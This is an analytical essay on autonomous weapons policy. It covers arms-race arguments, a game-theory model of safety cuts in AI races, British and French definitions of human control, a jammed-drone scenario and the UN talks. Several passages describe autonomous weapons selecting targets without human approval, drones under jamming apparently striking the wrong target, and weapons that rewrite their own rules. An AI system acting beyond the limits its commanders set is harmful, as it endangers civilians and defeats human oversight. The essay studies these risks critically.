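Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) pointed out that the memorandum never mentions the ethical use of AI. The memorandum neither mentions nor repeals the five principles. Defense One also described "meaningful human control" as a long-standing American preference that the new clause might undercut. The American standard is actually "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the memorandum leaves in place. But the memorandum orders officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy, which could eventually affect the principles.

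### Will rivals field such weapons?

The case for adopting AI weapons quickly depends on the premises that rivals will field them and that a force that delays will lose to those rivals. The Commission added the premise that rivals would not comply with a ban.

For the first premise, the Commission cited Russian ground vehicles with limited autonomy that were used in Syria, and the Blowfish A3, an armed Chinese drone said to be capable of autonomous strikes. This evidence was fairly thin, since the Russian vehicles performed poorly and the claim about the drone came from its maker's advertising, but it is enough to show that both countries were trying to develop autonomous weapons.

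Critics mostly object to the term "arms race". In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires rivalry to drive two or more states into abnormally fast growth in military spending. Normal growth is 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and in an arms race it exceeds 10%. One estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre puts the share at roughly 1% and describes an "adoption competition" over which military can put the technology to use.

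Scharre is right about the definition of an arms race, but AI is so cheap that competition over it could hardly meet that definition. If the Pentagon had doubled its AI research spending in 2021, its whole budget would have grown by only 0.7%. Two states could compete fiercely over targeting software without being in an arms race in Wallace's sense. Scharre still thinks the competition is dangerous and calls it a security dilemma.

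CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* raises other objections: profit drives AI development, the leading companies are not building weapons, and there is no agreed way to measure who is ahead. Hegseth's strategy blurs the line between commercial and military AI by putting the companies' newest models into military use. Progress is still hard to measure, however, so each side can believe that it is behind.

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that talk of a race can help create one by setting off a security dilemma. They describe how this could happen but don't measure how much of the competition it explains. If they are right, an American strategy that announces a race gives China a reason to compete. But American planners would still have to deal with Chinese autonomous drones, whatever led China to build them.

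### Does delay lose wars?

The second premise confuses the speed of a weapon in combat, which can be decisive, with the speed at which a military adopts new systems, which is measured in months or years. The Commission moved from the first to the second, and "speed wins" could mean either. A ship may need a gun that fires within a second, but that does not mean the navy should skip a year of testing.

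Even in combat, faster decisions may leave every side worse off. Work once asked what the United States should do if its rivals' "Terminators" made faster decisions, even bad ones. Scharre answers that each side might automate more to keep up, until wars escalate before political leaders can stop them. He compares this with automated share trading, which has contributed to sudden crashes. States have no equivalent of the regulators who can force all traders to pause.

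Arbel and Tokson argue that adopting AI first brings little lasting advantage. OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival four months later. Publication, copying and spying all spread knowledge, so a leader who speeds up may also speed up its competitors. They concede that leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chip-making machines have lasted decades, because these depend on factories and skills that are hard to copy. An autonomous weapon needs both software and advanced hardware, so a rival might copy a drone's software within months and still take years to mass-produce the drone.

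A lead of a few months could matter if a war began in that time. But governments rarely know when a war will begin, and the harm from hurried testing can outweigh the time saved. Scharre cites the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. Under schedule pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members.

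The Defense Innovation Board, by contrast, noted that American nuclear-powered warships had run for more than 6,900 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Navy built many of them during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so military competition evidently does not rule out careful engineering. Unlike military AI, however, a reactor does not have to work while an enemy tries to confuse its sensors.

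### Would rivals keep a ban?

The Commission's strongest argument against a ban was that nobody could verify it. Its prediction that Russia and China would cheat had less support. It pointed out that neither country had published anything like Directive 3000.09, but a government that keeps its procedures secret may still have them and may still comply with a treaty.

The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* contrasts the Commission's confidence in autonomous weapons with the view of human rights and arms control groups that fully autonomous weapons cannot be trusted to obey the law. East Asia Forum's *Human decisions still needed in artificial intelligence for war* (2021) urged President Joe Biden to reject the Commission's advice on a ban. *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (Pascal and Hwang, 2019) argued for both competing and cooperating with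 China.

The Commission proposed a pledge to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches. It admitted that nobody could verify such a pledge, but thought that it could still be stabilising. It called the situation a prisoner's dilemma and said that states would have less reason to automate their launch systems if they were confident that others had not done so.

The situation the Commission describes is closer to an assurance game than to a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other, so even an unverified promise can help. Such a promise does little in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side gains by cheating even when it knows the other will cooperate.

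States' incentives may differ from weapon to weapon. A state gains little from an automatic nuclear launch system if its rivals have none, but it might gain a good deal from munitions that can still find targets under jamming when its rivals' munitions can't. So the Commission could consistently support the nuclear pledge and oppose a total ban on autonomous weapons. Under its argument, states might still accept limits on some of these weapons, such as those that target people, if they saw little advantage in cheating. The Commission allowed for future rules on specific technologies if states could verify compliance.

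### A model of a race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) use a mathematical model to show how competition can make developers less careful. The model describes a race to build the first very powerful AI, but they say it can also apply to other technologies where finishing first brings a large advantage.

In the model, *n* teams compete. Each has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' systems have no effect.

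Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, so when *e* is 1 the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If two teams have µ = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own, each team cares only about its chance of winning with a system that works. If both choose complete safety, that chance is 50% for each.

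If team A cuts its safety to 0.9, team B wins only when its capability exceeds A's by more than 0.1, which has a probability of 0.9² ÷ 2, or 40.5%. A therefore wins 59.5% of the time. Its chance of winning with a working system rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 53.6%, but B has the same reason to cut its own safety.

| A's safety | B's safety | A's chance of winning | A's chance of winning with a working system |
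|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 59.5% | 53.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 59.5% | 23.8% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 40.5% | 24.3% |

Both teams stop cutting at 0.5. If A alone then moves to 0.4 or 0.6, it does worse. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is now 50%, and each team is half as likely to succeed as when both were completely safe.

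When teams have no information about capabilities, the equilibrium level of safety is *s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is enmity, *n* is the number of teams and µ reflects how much capabilities vary. Safety falls as enmity or the number of teams rises. It increases with µ because reducing safety makes less difference to who wins when capabilities vary more.

Knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. In one example, A's capability is 0.8 and B's is 0.6. If each knows only its own capability, each chooses a safety level of half that figure, so A wins with a safety level of 0.4 and a 60% risk of disaster. If both know both figures, A limits its safety level to its lead of 0.2. Its score is then 0.6, which B can't beat even with no precautions, and the risk of disaster is 80%.

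Averaged over all possible capabilities, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster:

| Race | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Same, but enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Same as the first, but µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Same as the first, but five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |

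### How well the model fits armed forces

Armed forces fear a rival's success, and testing takes time. Hegseth's judgment that delay is a greater risk than imperfect alignment is the kind of choice the model predicts from a team with high enmity. Such a choice can be reasonable for each side given what the other is doing, and still leave both worse off than if they had agreed to be careful.

The idea of a finish line doesn't fit military competition in AI well because, as Arbel and Tokson point out, there is no moment when one side wins and the rest stop. Every army can field its weapons, so the safety of the trailing army's weapons matters too. If two armies each deploy a system with a 50% chance of serious failure, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails seriously is 75%.

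The model also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. This is plausible for an accident that starts a nuclear war. But when a munition kills thirty villagers, the army that launched it may suffer much less than the villagers do, and would then have less reason to be careful than a team in the model.

The model is too pessimistic in another respect, because it treats safety only as a disadvantage. A munition that attacks its own side's lorries is ineffective as well as unsafe, and the Commission argued that commanders would not use AI systems that routinely failed. Armies therefore have a selfish reason to test for faults that endanger their own troops or waste their ammunition, but a weaker one to test for harm to civilians.

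States also compete for decades, whereas the teams in the model choose only once, so states can watch each other and respond to restraint with restraint. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that trust, joint projects and agreements could reduce enmity or move teams away from the dangerous equilibrium.

The model's result about information need not count against the talks that the Commission wanted with Russia and China. The dangerous knowledge in the model is about capability, and the Commission mostly wanted to discuss doctrine, testing and the risk of escalation. Two governments could explain how they test a drone without revealing how well it fights, although their intelligence services will be trying to find that out.

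## British and French defence policy on human control

Britain and France, like the United States, worry about falling behind rivals, and both have promised not to build fully autonomous weapons. They use different tests for full autonomy. France considers a weapon fully autonomous if it can change its own rules. Britain used to ask whether a machine understood its orders as a person would, but its officials now judge case by case whether people are involved enough.

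### The British doctrine note of 2011

The UK Ministry of Defence published *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a joint doctrine note, in March 2011, when British forces were using armed Reaper drones in Afghanistan. Shields explains in *Joint Doctrine Note 2/11*, a review for the Royal Air Force's journal, that such notes cover fast-moving subjects and are checked less rigorously than formal doctrine. The ministry wanted to start a debate and warned that the note did not describe a consensus. The campaign group Drone Wars UK reported in *New MoD document on use of drones, same old spin* that the press coverage so horrified officials that they took the note off the ministry's website for six months.

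One concern in the note was that distance makes war easier to start, an objection Sparrow, Sharkey and Asaro had already made. As an example, the ministry cited strikes in Pakistan and Yemen that used only unmanned aircraft, although very capable manned ones were available, and kept ground troops out of danger. The ministry thought force on a similar scale would have been unlikely without drones.

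That is plausible, but nobody can observe what the same leaders would have done without them. The ministry also argued the other side, saying that commanders have a moral duty to reduce loss of life and that newspapers do not object to bomb-disposal robots. A drone crew can watch a place for hours and decide in an air-conditioned cabin, under less stress than a pilot in a fast jet. But an insurgent can portray a country that kills remotely as a cowardly bully, which matters in a war for public support.

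On autonomy, the ministry repeated Arkin's point that a robot feels no anger, and cited the massacre by American troops at My Lai in Vietnam. But a robot does not know why it is attacking and cannot imagine the consequences. The ministry asked whether there was still time to make policy, or whether technology had already set everyone on an "incremental and involuntary journey towards a Terminator-like reality".

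The word "incremental" is more important than the film reference that got the headlines, because the ministry saw a danger that a service could get most of the way to weapons that attack without human intervention through a series of ordinary upgrades. It described a drone that searches an area for one type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who authorises the attack. Letting the same drone fire based on its own sensors would, the ministry said, be "only a small technical step". This would also be legal, in its view, if the software properly assessed distinction and proportionality and satisfied the rules of engagement. The ministry expected that to be very hard except where targets were easy to tell apart and the surroundings were uncluttered. It said it had no intention of developing systems without human intervention in the weapon command chain.

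### An unusually demanding definition

The note distinguishes automated systems from autonomous ones. An automated system follows pre-defined rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. An autonomous system understands "higher level intent and direction", perceives its surroundings, and chooses between courses of action without depending on human oversight. The ministry added that such a system would in effect be self-aware and would need to understand a situation as well as a human does.

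No weapon could meet that standard in 2011. The ministry said that no unmanned aircraft in service or in development was autonomous, and that even very complex systems should count as automated if they follow rules or instructions and lack a human level of understanding. The munition over the supply road would therefore be automated, even though it selects which lorry to attack.

The note is inconsistent in applying its own definition. It describes C-RAM, a gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, as fully automated in the legal part of the chapter, but as an autonomous weapon system a few pages later.

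In 2017 the UK Ministry of Defence replaced the note with formal doctrine, *JDP 0-30.2*, which kept essentially the same definition. Under that definition, a country can promise never to build autonomous weapons without giving up anything engineers know how to make. The Verge's *UK government says humans will always be in charge* described the new doctrine as a commitment to human control that critics considered limited. The following year, a House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence complained that the definition differed from those of most other governments.

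The ministry had a reasonable motive for the distinction, which was to stop people from confusing remotely piloted drones with machines that make their own decisions. The note also discusses at length how the law applies to highly automated weapons. The definition did more harm in public statements than in the note, because a listener would assume that "autonomous" covered a drone that chooses its own targets.

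In 2011, the ministry reported a rough consensus that artificial intelligence was between five and fifteen years away. AI agents can now take a goal in plain language and plan their own steps towards it, which meets part of the ministry's definition of an autonomous system. Whether they understand a situation as a person does is still disputed, so the ministry could continue to call a weapon run by such an agent automated rather than autonomous.

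### Involvement, oversight and a minister's remark

Britain's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, allows AI in weapons but requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. Like the American standard of appropriate human judgment, this does not require a person to approve each strike.

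In December 2023 another House of Lords committee, on AI in weapons, published *Proceed with Caution*. The committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, and suggested separate ones for full and partial autonomy. A weapon would be fully autonomous if, once activated, it could find and attack targets with no further action by an operator. The Phalanx gun does that, so under this definition Britain would have had to admit that it already owned such weapons. The government declined to adopt a definition in its reply of February 2024.

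In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, quoted by the Financial Times, Britain said it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. It defined these as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. Whether a weapon is fully autonomous now depends on how people use it, which is a more sensible test than whether it is self-aware. But the promise has become nearly circular, because Britain has undertaken not to have weapons with too little human involvement while reserving the right to decide how much is enough.

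The ministry's rules on dependable AI, Joint Service Publication 936, came out in November 2024. They turn the principles of the 2022 policy into duties for people who build, buy and use AI, and each defence organisation has to name a senior officer responsible for applying them. Their standard is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional development.

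The key word has gone from "intervention" in 2011 to "involvement" in 2022 and "oversight" in 2024. This looks like a retreat, since someone can oversee a system without ever doing anything to it, but it may be a smaller one than it seems because the 2024 rules cover all defence AI, including software unrelated to weapons. Critics doubt that oversight means much when a machine sets the pace. Drone Wars UK's *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI* makes this complaint about ASGARD, a British AI system for finding targets, and predicts that its users will rubber-stamp the output.

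At the end of May 2026, Al Carns, Britain's armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that there must always be a human in the loop. He also said that forces must be able to take the human out "when required", because adversaries won't care about having one. The two statements contradict each other if being in the loop means that a human starts each attack. Carns insisted that he was within existing policy and would stick to Britain's strict rules on autonomous weapons.

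He was probably right about the policy. If the context determines how much human involvement is appropriate, an official can argue that under jamming or a mass attack, people can do no more than choose the type of target beforehand. Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, told the newspaper that no British commitment explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions. She warned that removing them could put heavy pressure on the legal rules about responsibility and the protection of civilians.

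The government's Defence Investment Plan followed on 30 June. According to MiGFlug's *The UK's Drones Won't Always Ask Permission to Fire* (2026), an article on a commercial aviation website, the plan says that at least some future weapons will make targeting decisions without a person authorising each strike. MiGFlug presents this as the end of an old rule. But the 2022 policy did not require approval of each strike, so the plan may only have stated explicitly what the policy already allowed.

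Changes in the ministry's advisers and procedures could matter more than the wording of its policy. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* reports that the ministry has replaced its AI ethics panel with an AI expert group and given a new taskforce £100 million to speed up AI adoption, with exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls. How strictly the policy's standard is applied depends on officials' judgment, and these changes favour officials who want to move quickly.

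### The French dividing line

In April 2019 Florence Parly, then the French armed forces minister, promised that the Terminator would not parade on Bastille Day. In the *Compte rendu n° 72* (2020) of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the chair of the defence committee said that public fear of killer robots had prompted the remark. A report to the Assemblée nationale found that the French forces saw no operational interest in a fully autonomous lethal weapon, because any weapon has to fit into a chain of command.

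In January 2020 Parly asked the Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the minister, for its opinion. Its *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* (2021) divides the weapons into two groups.

- A fully autonomous lethal weapon can change its own operating rules, especially those on attacking targets, beyond the limits set for it. It can also act without any human commander having assessed the situation.
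- A partially autonomous lethal weapon can identify, classify, intercept and attack targets, but only as a task that a commander has assigned after assessing the situation. The task has limits of time and space, and the weapon has safeguards against failure and misuse.

The committee rejected the first group outright, including its manufacture and export, and accepted the second under conditions. It avoided describing machines in human terms. It pointed out that a machine can't be responsible for anything, because people write the software, including any rule that lets a system disregard its other rules.

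This line also permits existing weapons. The Phalanx gun is at most partially autonomous, and so is the munition over the supply road. In War on the Rocks, a committee member described partially autonomous weapons as having both benefits and risks that could be ethically acceptable. Like Britain, France gave up nothing it already had. But the French definition covers software that rewrites its own rules of attack, which engineers might soon be able to build, whereas the British one required a machine with human understanding. The committee thought fully autonomous weapons were possible in the medium term, so a drone that enters service now may still be flying when somebody offers an update that would make it fully autonomous and no longer permitted.

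Two of the committee's reasons for the ban concern obedience. A weapon that alters its own orders breaks the chain of command, and the French constitution requires that the country's leaders have free use of the armed forces. Both objections would hold even if the weapon harmed fewer civilians than soldiers do, so Arkin's main argument does not address them.

The committee also saw no assurance that such weapons would comply with the law of armed conflict. It gave the example of an armed person with an adult's build and a child's face. Even trained soldiers don't always respond to such a person in the same way, so a programmer would have no agreed response to encode. The committee also held that these weapons would offend the honour and dignity of French soldiers and might cause an identity crisis in the forces.

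This position has a gap, because the committee could not rule out exceptional cases in which a commander would accept a weapon overriding its specifications for an advantage in battle. It therefore wanted technical and organisational safeguards, as well as proper use, to uphold the limit. That precaution is sound, but it shows that the committee expected commanders to be tempted.

The opinion is advisory, and the ministry did not adopt it immediately. ActuIA, a French AI news site, quotes the ministry as promising to study it carefully. The ministry condemned any wish to develop, use or export weapons that could change their own rules on lethal force beyond the limits originally set.

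### The conditions for partially autonomous weapons

The committee issued 25 guidelines. Those that bear most directly on control are:

- For each mission, commanders set the target, the limits of time and space, other constraints and the rules of engagement. The weapon must never operate without these limits or be able to leave them by itself.
- Only the chain of command may change the targets during a mission or cancel it.
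- One weapon may not give another a mission outside the original limits unless the chain of command has approved it.
- Commanders evaluate the consequences of every lethal action.
- The weapon has mechanisms that keep it under human control, including an emergency shutdown if necessary.
- Engineers test the functions that choose and attack targets, and any change to the weapon's field of use goes through a regulated technical process.
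- Lawyers carry out a full review whenever a lethal weapon gains the ability to make such decisions, and again if later changes could undermine the first review.
- Everyone from the designer to the user has a defined responsibility, and every level of command receives training.

Another guideline requires commanders to explicitly approve new limits, however urgent the situation. The official English text is a little vague on this, but the French original, *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021), is clear.

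Like the British in 2011, the Defence Ethics Committee feared that leaders will be tempted to use force when their own soldiers are safe. It also worried that the people supervising the weapon might come to trust it blindly or lose confidence in their ability to take over. Its main answer to this is training, which may not be enough, because an operator who has watched a machine get 500 targets right will find it hard to stay alert for the next one.

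### Weapons that learn in use

The committee accepted that a partially autonomous weapon might carry machine-learning software able to change its own rules, or another weapon's, during a mission, but said the chain of command must still prevail. It asked the ministry to specify the conditions under which a weapon may learn during a mission and use what it has learned. It gave off-line learning as an example of good practice, because engineers then control both the data and the changes to the system.

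Suppose an enemy starts hiding rocket launchers under hay. With off-line learning, the drone records images during its flight. After it returns, engineers use them to retrain the software, test it on real hay wagons, and install the update a week later. A drone with on-line learning would adjust its own software during the flight. It might find more launchers that afternoon, but nobody would have checked whether it had also started to classify farmers' wagons as launchers.

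The committee had three main objections to letting a weapon learn during a mission. The weapon might behave in ways nobody wanted, its reliability would be hard to control over time, and its abilities could drift from what its commanders intended and its operators had trained for. The committee did not go as far as the Red Cross, which considers such weapons probably unlawful.

The hay example also shows a weakness in the French position. If a drone ordered to attack rocket launchers learns to recognise launchers differently, its rules have not changed. It still has orders to attack launchers in the same area and before the same deadline, but it will now fire at things it would not have attacked that morning. A lawyer who reads only the mission limits would miss the change, so the conditions on learning have to cover recognition as well as orders.

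Arkin's ethical adaptor would fit the French conditions quite well, because it can only make a robot more restrained.

France has since moved somewhat closer to British flexibility. The Defence Ethics Committee returned to the subject in January 2025 with its *Opinion on the use of artificial intelligence technologies* (*Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*). The opinion ties human decisions to the context, such as whether the surroundings are hostile, and recommends that commanders be able to vary how much some functions are automated. Those decisions remain subject to the commander's assessment of the situation and must be reported to a higher authority.

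### A drone loses its link

An armed drone patrols a square of countryside, ten kilometres on each side, for ninety minutes. Its operator has approved only mobile rocket launchers as targets, and the commander has confirmed that no civilians are in the square. After twenty minutes the enemy jams the data link. Half an hour later the drone finds an object that its software classifies as a launcher.

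A British officer would first have to find out how much human involvement officials had considered appropriate for this drone in this setting. If they had decided that approving the type of target, area and time was enough, the drone would be allowed to fire. Under the stricter 2011 note, whoever was legally responsible for a long mission in a complex setting was expected to supervise it throughout. This implied a two-way link, though not necessarily a continuous one. The note also mentioned that airspace rules require a predictable response to a lost link, but a drone programmed to carry on and attack would meet that requirement as well as one programmed to fly home.

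Under the French opinion, the drone is partially autonomous, and losing the link does not by itself cancel its mission. It may not switch to an enemy headquarters it spots, because nobody has approved that target. It also may not follow a launcher out of the square or send another drone after it. The British phrase alone does not settle these questions.

The launcher inside the square is a harder case. The Defence Ethics Committee wanted safeguards to stop commanders from giving up their duties to assess the situation and report on it. A jammed drone cannot report, and its commander cannot send it a new assessment. The committee lists constant communication and self-destruction after a lost link only as examples of control measures to choose from, so a French officer could argue that the commander's assessment before the jamming still covers the attack.

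That depends on how long the assessment stays true. A car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour crosses the square in ten minutes, so after half an hour of jamming the commander can infer very little from the earlier check about who is there. An assessment might stay true much longer at sea, where a merchant ship doing 15 knots, or about 28 kilometres an hour, would need more than three and a half hours to cross a closed zone 100 kilometres wide. Either country could sensibly let the drone continue over the sea and call it off over the roads. But neither "context-appropriate involvement" nor the French demand for limits of time and space sets a maximum age for an assessment.

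Armies under fire have not been willing to accept the simplest rule, which is to stop attacking whenever the link to the operator drops, because an enemy could then protect its launchers with a jammer. AI-guided drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming interferes, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). The Financial Times describes one Ukrainian model, the Saker Scout, that can find and strike 47 preset categories of military equipment, as well as infantry.

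Something like the lost-link case may already have happened. On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility accidentally struck one in Latvia. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that the Latvian military had discussed a theory that jamming confused the drones and they locked on to the wrong facility by themselves. If so, they probably identified the Latvian facility as the type of target they were meant to hit.

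A limit on area would not have helped if the drones could no longer determine their position. A time limit is more robust, since an enemy can't jam a clock inside the drone, but a drone could still reach the wrong oil depot within an hour. The better safeguard is a software rule that forbids any attack when the drone can't reliably determine its position. The French demand for technical safeguards against failure gives a French official good grounds to insist on such a rule, while a British official would have to decide that the context called for it.

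## China, Russia and the United Nations talks

A rule against drones attacking after they lose track of their position would protect more people if every army followed it. Governments have discussed common rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. Russia has used that power to resist binding rules on autonomous weapons. The ban China says it supports would cover only a kind of weapon that hardly any army would want.

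### China's five conditions

In April 2018 China gave the CCW's expert group a position paper that lists five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon:

1. It carries enough of a payload to kill.
2. No human intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of the conditions, the setting or the target.
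5. It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations.

A weapon has to meet all five criteria to fall under the definition. The munition over the supply road does not, because it attacks only vehicles that match its profile and does not learn in flight, even though nobody can control or stop it once the enemy jams its link. A sentry gun that fires at people by itself is also outside the definition if it has an off switch.

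Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese military, argued in 2018 that China's position was unlikely to stop it from building its own autonomous weapons. China's definition of such weapons supports her argument. An army could neither aim nor stop a weapon that met all five conditions, and existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. China could therefore ban weapons that fit the definition and keep developing armed drones like the Blowfish A3. Human Rights Watch (2021) also listed China as favouring a ban "on use only", which would still allow research and production.

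China says governments should agree on what they are regulating before they regulate it, and should not prejudge the outcome in a way that holds back AI. This is a reasonable worry about image-recognition software, which a delivery robot needs as much as a munition does. But it does not explain the conditions that the weapon be impossible to stop and attack regardless of target, since no civilian industry needs such a machine.

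In 2022 China proposed a fuller scheme that divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. Unacceptable weapons have the five characteristics, while acceptable weapons stay under human control and people can suspend them at any time. The jammed munition fits neither category, because it lacks at least one of the five characteristics but nobody can suspend it. The same is true of many of the weapons that armies now want for use under jamming.

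In its 2021 position paper on military AI, China warns against an arms race and asks states, especially the major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage. It also calls on them to keep weapons under human control and respect ethical norms. The paper is consistent with both fear of the security dilemma and hope of slowing down a stronger rival. It proposes no inspections or numerical limits that would help outsiders tell which motive was behind it.

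China has said little more since then. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate spoke for about a minute at most, welcoming the experts' work and asking for a "mutually acceptable mandate", according to the United Nations transcript. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations described China's stance as "carefully cultivated ambiguity" in *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*, an AFP story in The Straits Times. China can remain ambiguous because Russia and the United States are blocking progress in the talks.

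### Russia's case that existing law is enough

Russia told the same preparatory meeting that international humanitarian law fully applies to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for "preventive additional restrictions or prohibitions". It expects such weapons to reduce the harm that the law is meant to prevent. It considers human control important for compliance, but wants each state to decide what form that control takes.

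Existing law applies to autonomous weapons, and nobody in Geneva disputes this. An attack on a bus full of civilians is equally unlawful whether a soldier or a machine carries it out. But the rules leave open questions that autonomous weapons raise, such as whether an attack begins when someone activates the weapon or when it dives. A state that may choose its own form of control can answer these questions in its own favour. For example, it could decide that a planner who picked a type of lorry as a target in the morning was still in control of the weapon that afternoon.

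The CCW's history also counts against Russia's objection to preventive rules. The convention's parties adopted the protocol on blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used such lasers widely, although international law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering.

Russia wants the talks to stay in Geneva. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2025) called the expert group the best forum for discussing military AI, and its delegate said in September 2026 that taking the issue elsewhere would be counterproductive. South Korea and India also warned against splitting the work between forums, since rules made without the major military powers might not affect them. Geneva also benefits Russia because it has a veto there, unlike in the UN General Assembly.

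### Talks from 2014 to 2025

The early meetings were informal, and a group of governmental experts took over in 2017. Delegations' proposals ranged from a binding treaty to no new legal measures, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, 40 countries had called for new law. Human Rights Watch held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing negotiations. The United States suggested spending two years on a code of conduct, but the idea found little support. The conference gave the experts ten more days in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures.

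The group received a better mandate in 2023, when the parties asked it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", though they did not decide whether the instrument would be binding. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft and kept revising it as delegations commented. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* (Varella, 2025) describes a session in which delegates worked through this "rolling text" section by section. The group met for thirty days over three years.

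Some governments meanwhile raised the subject in the UN General Assembly. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution that led to its first meeting on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2025) counted 96 countries at that meeting in May 2025, and more than 120 that supported negotiating a treaty, though none of them could make the CCW negotiate one.

### What the Red Cross wants

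In October 2023, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly called for a treaty by 2026. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose effects their users cannot predict, and to restrict the rest.

The two bans deal with different problems. A sentry gun that fires at people might behave quite predictably, while a munition that targets only tanks might be impossible to predict if it keeps retraining its own recognition software. The munition over the supply road targets vehicles and has fixed software, so it would probably fall outside both bans and be subject only to the restrictions.

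In a speech, *Preserving human control over the use of force*, Spoljaric also warned that such weapons could reach armed groups and police forces. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the UN human rights office expects criminal organisations to obtain weapons that target people more easily unless states prohibit them. A treaty among states would not bind criminal gangs, but it could reduce the number of factories making weapons that gangs could steal or buy.

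### The experts' text of September 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus at the end of a session that ran into the early hours of 5 September. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that it contains:

- a description of what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon;
- confirmation that humanitarian law applies, with related prohibitions and regulations;
- a requirement of control and human judgment, to ensure compliance with the law;
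- measures to reduce risk, based on users being able to understand the weapon's expected effects;
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

The American delegate was especially pleased with the description, which the group had tried for years to find. Italy's delegate said that people may exercise the control and judgment "directly or indirectly". That wording is broad enough that a planner who chooses the target profile and then loses contact could claim to have exercised control indirectly.

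An earlier draft had gone further. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what Russia, the United States and others removed from it. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which relays a Washington Post investigation, reports that the American and Russian delegations spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day, after the UN switched off its cameras and observers left. Each of the two had about ten legal experts, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. The table applies the main deletions to the munition.

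| Removed from the text | What it might have required |
|---|---|
| References to design and development | The company that builds the munition, not only the army that launches it, has to plan for civilians on the road |
| Predictability and reliability | Engineers know how often it will mistake a civilian lorry for a military one |
| Explainability and traceability | Investigators can work out why it dived at the villagers' lorry |
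| Human review of targets that AI identifies | Somebody looks at the lorry before the munition attacks |
| Ethical considerations in use | The commander considers more than whether the strike is legal |

The loss of the human review rule matters most for this munition, because the rule would have kept it from attacking while its link was jammed. Part of the predictability requirement remains, since users must still be able to understand the weapon's expected effects, but this is vaguer than having to show that the weapon is reliable.

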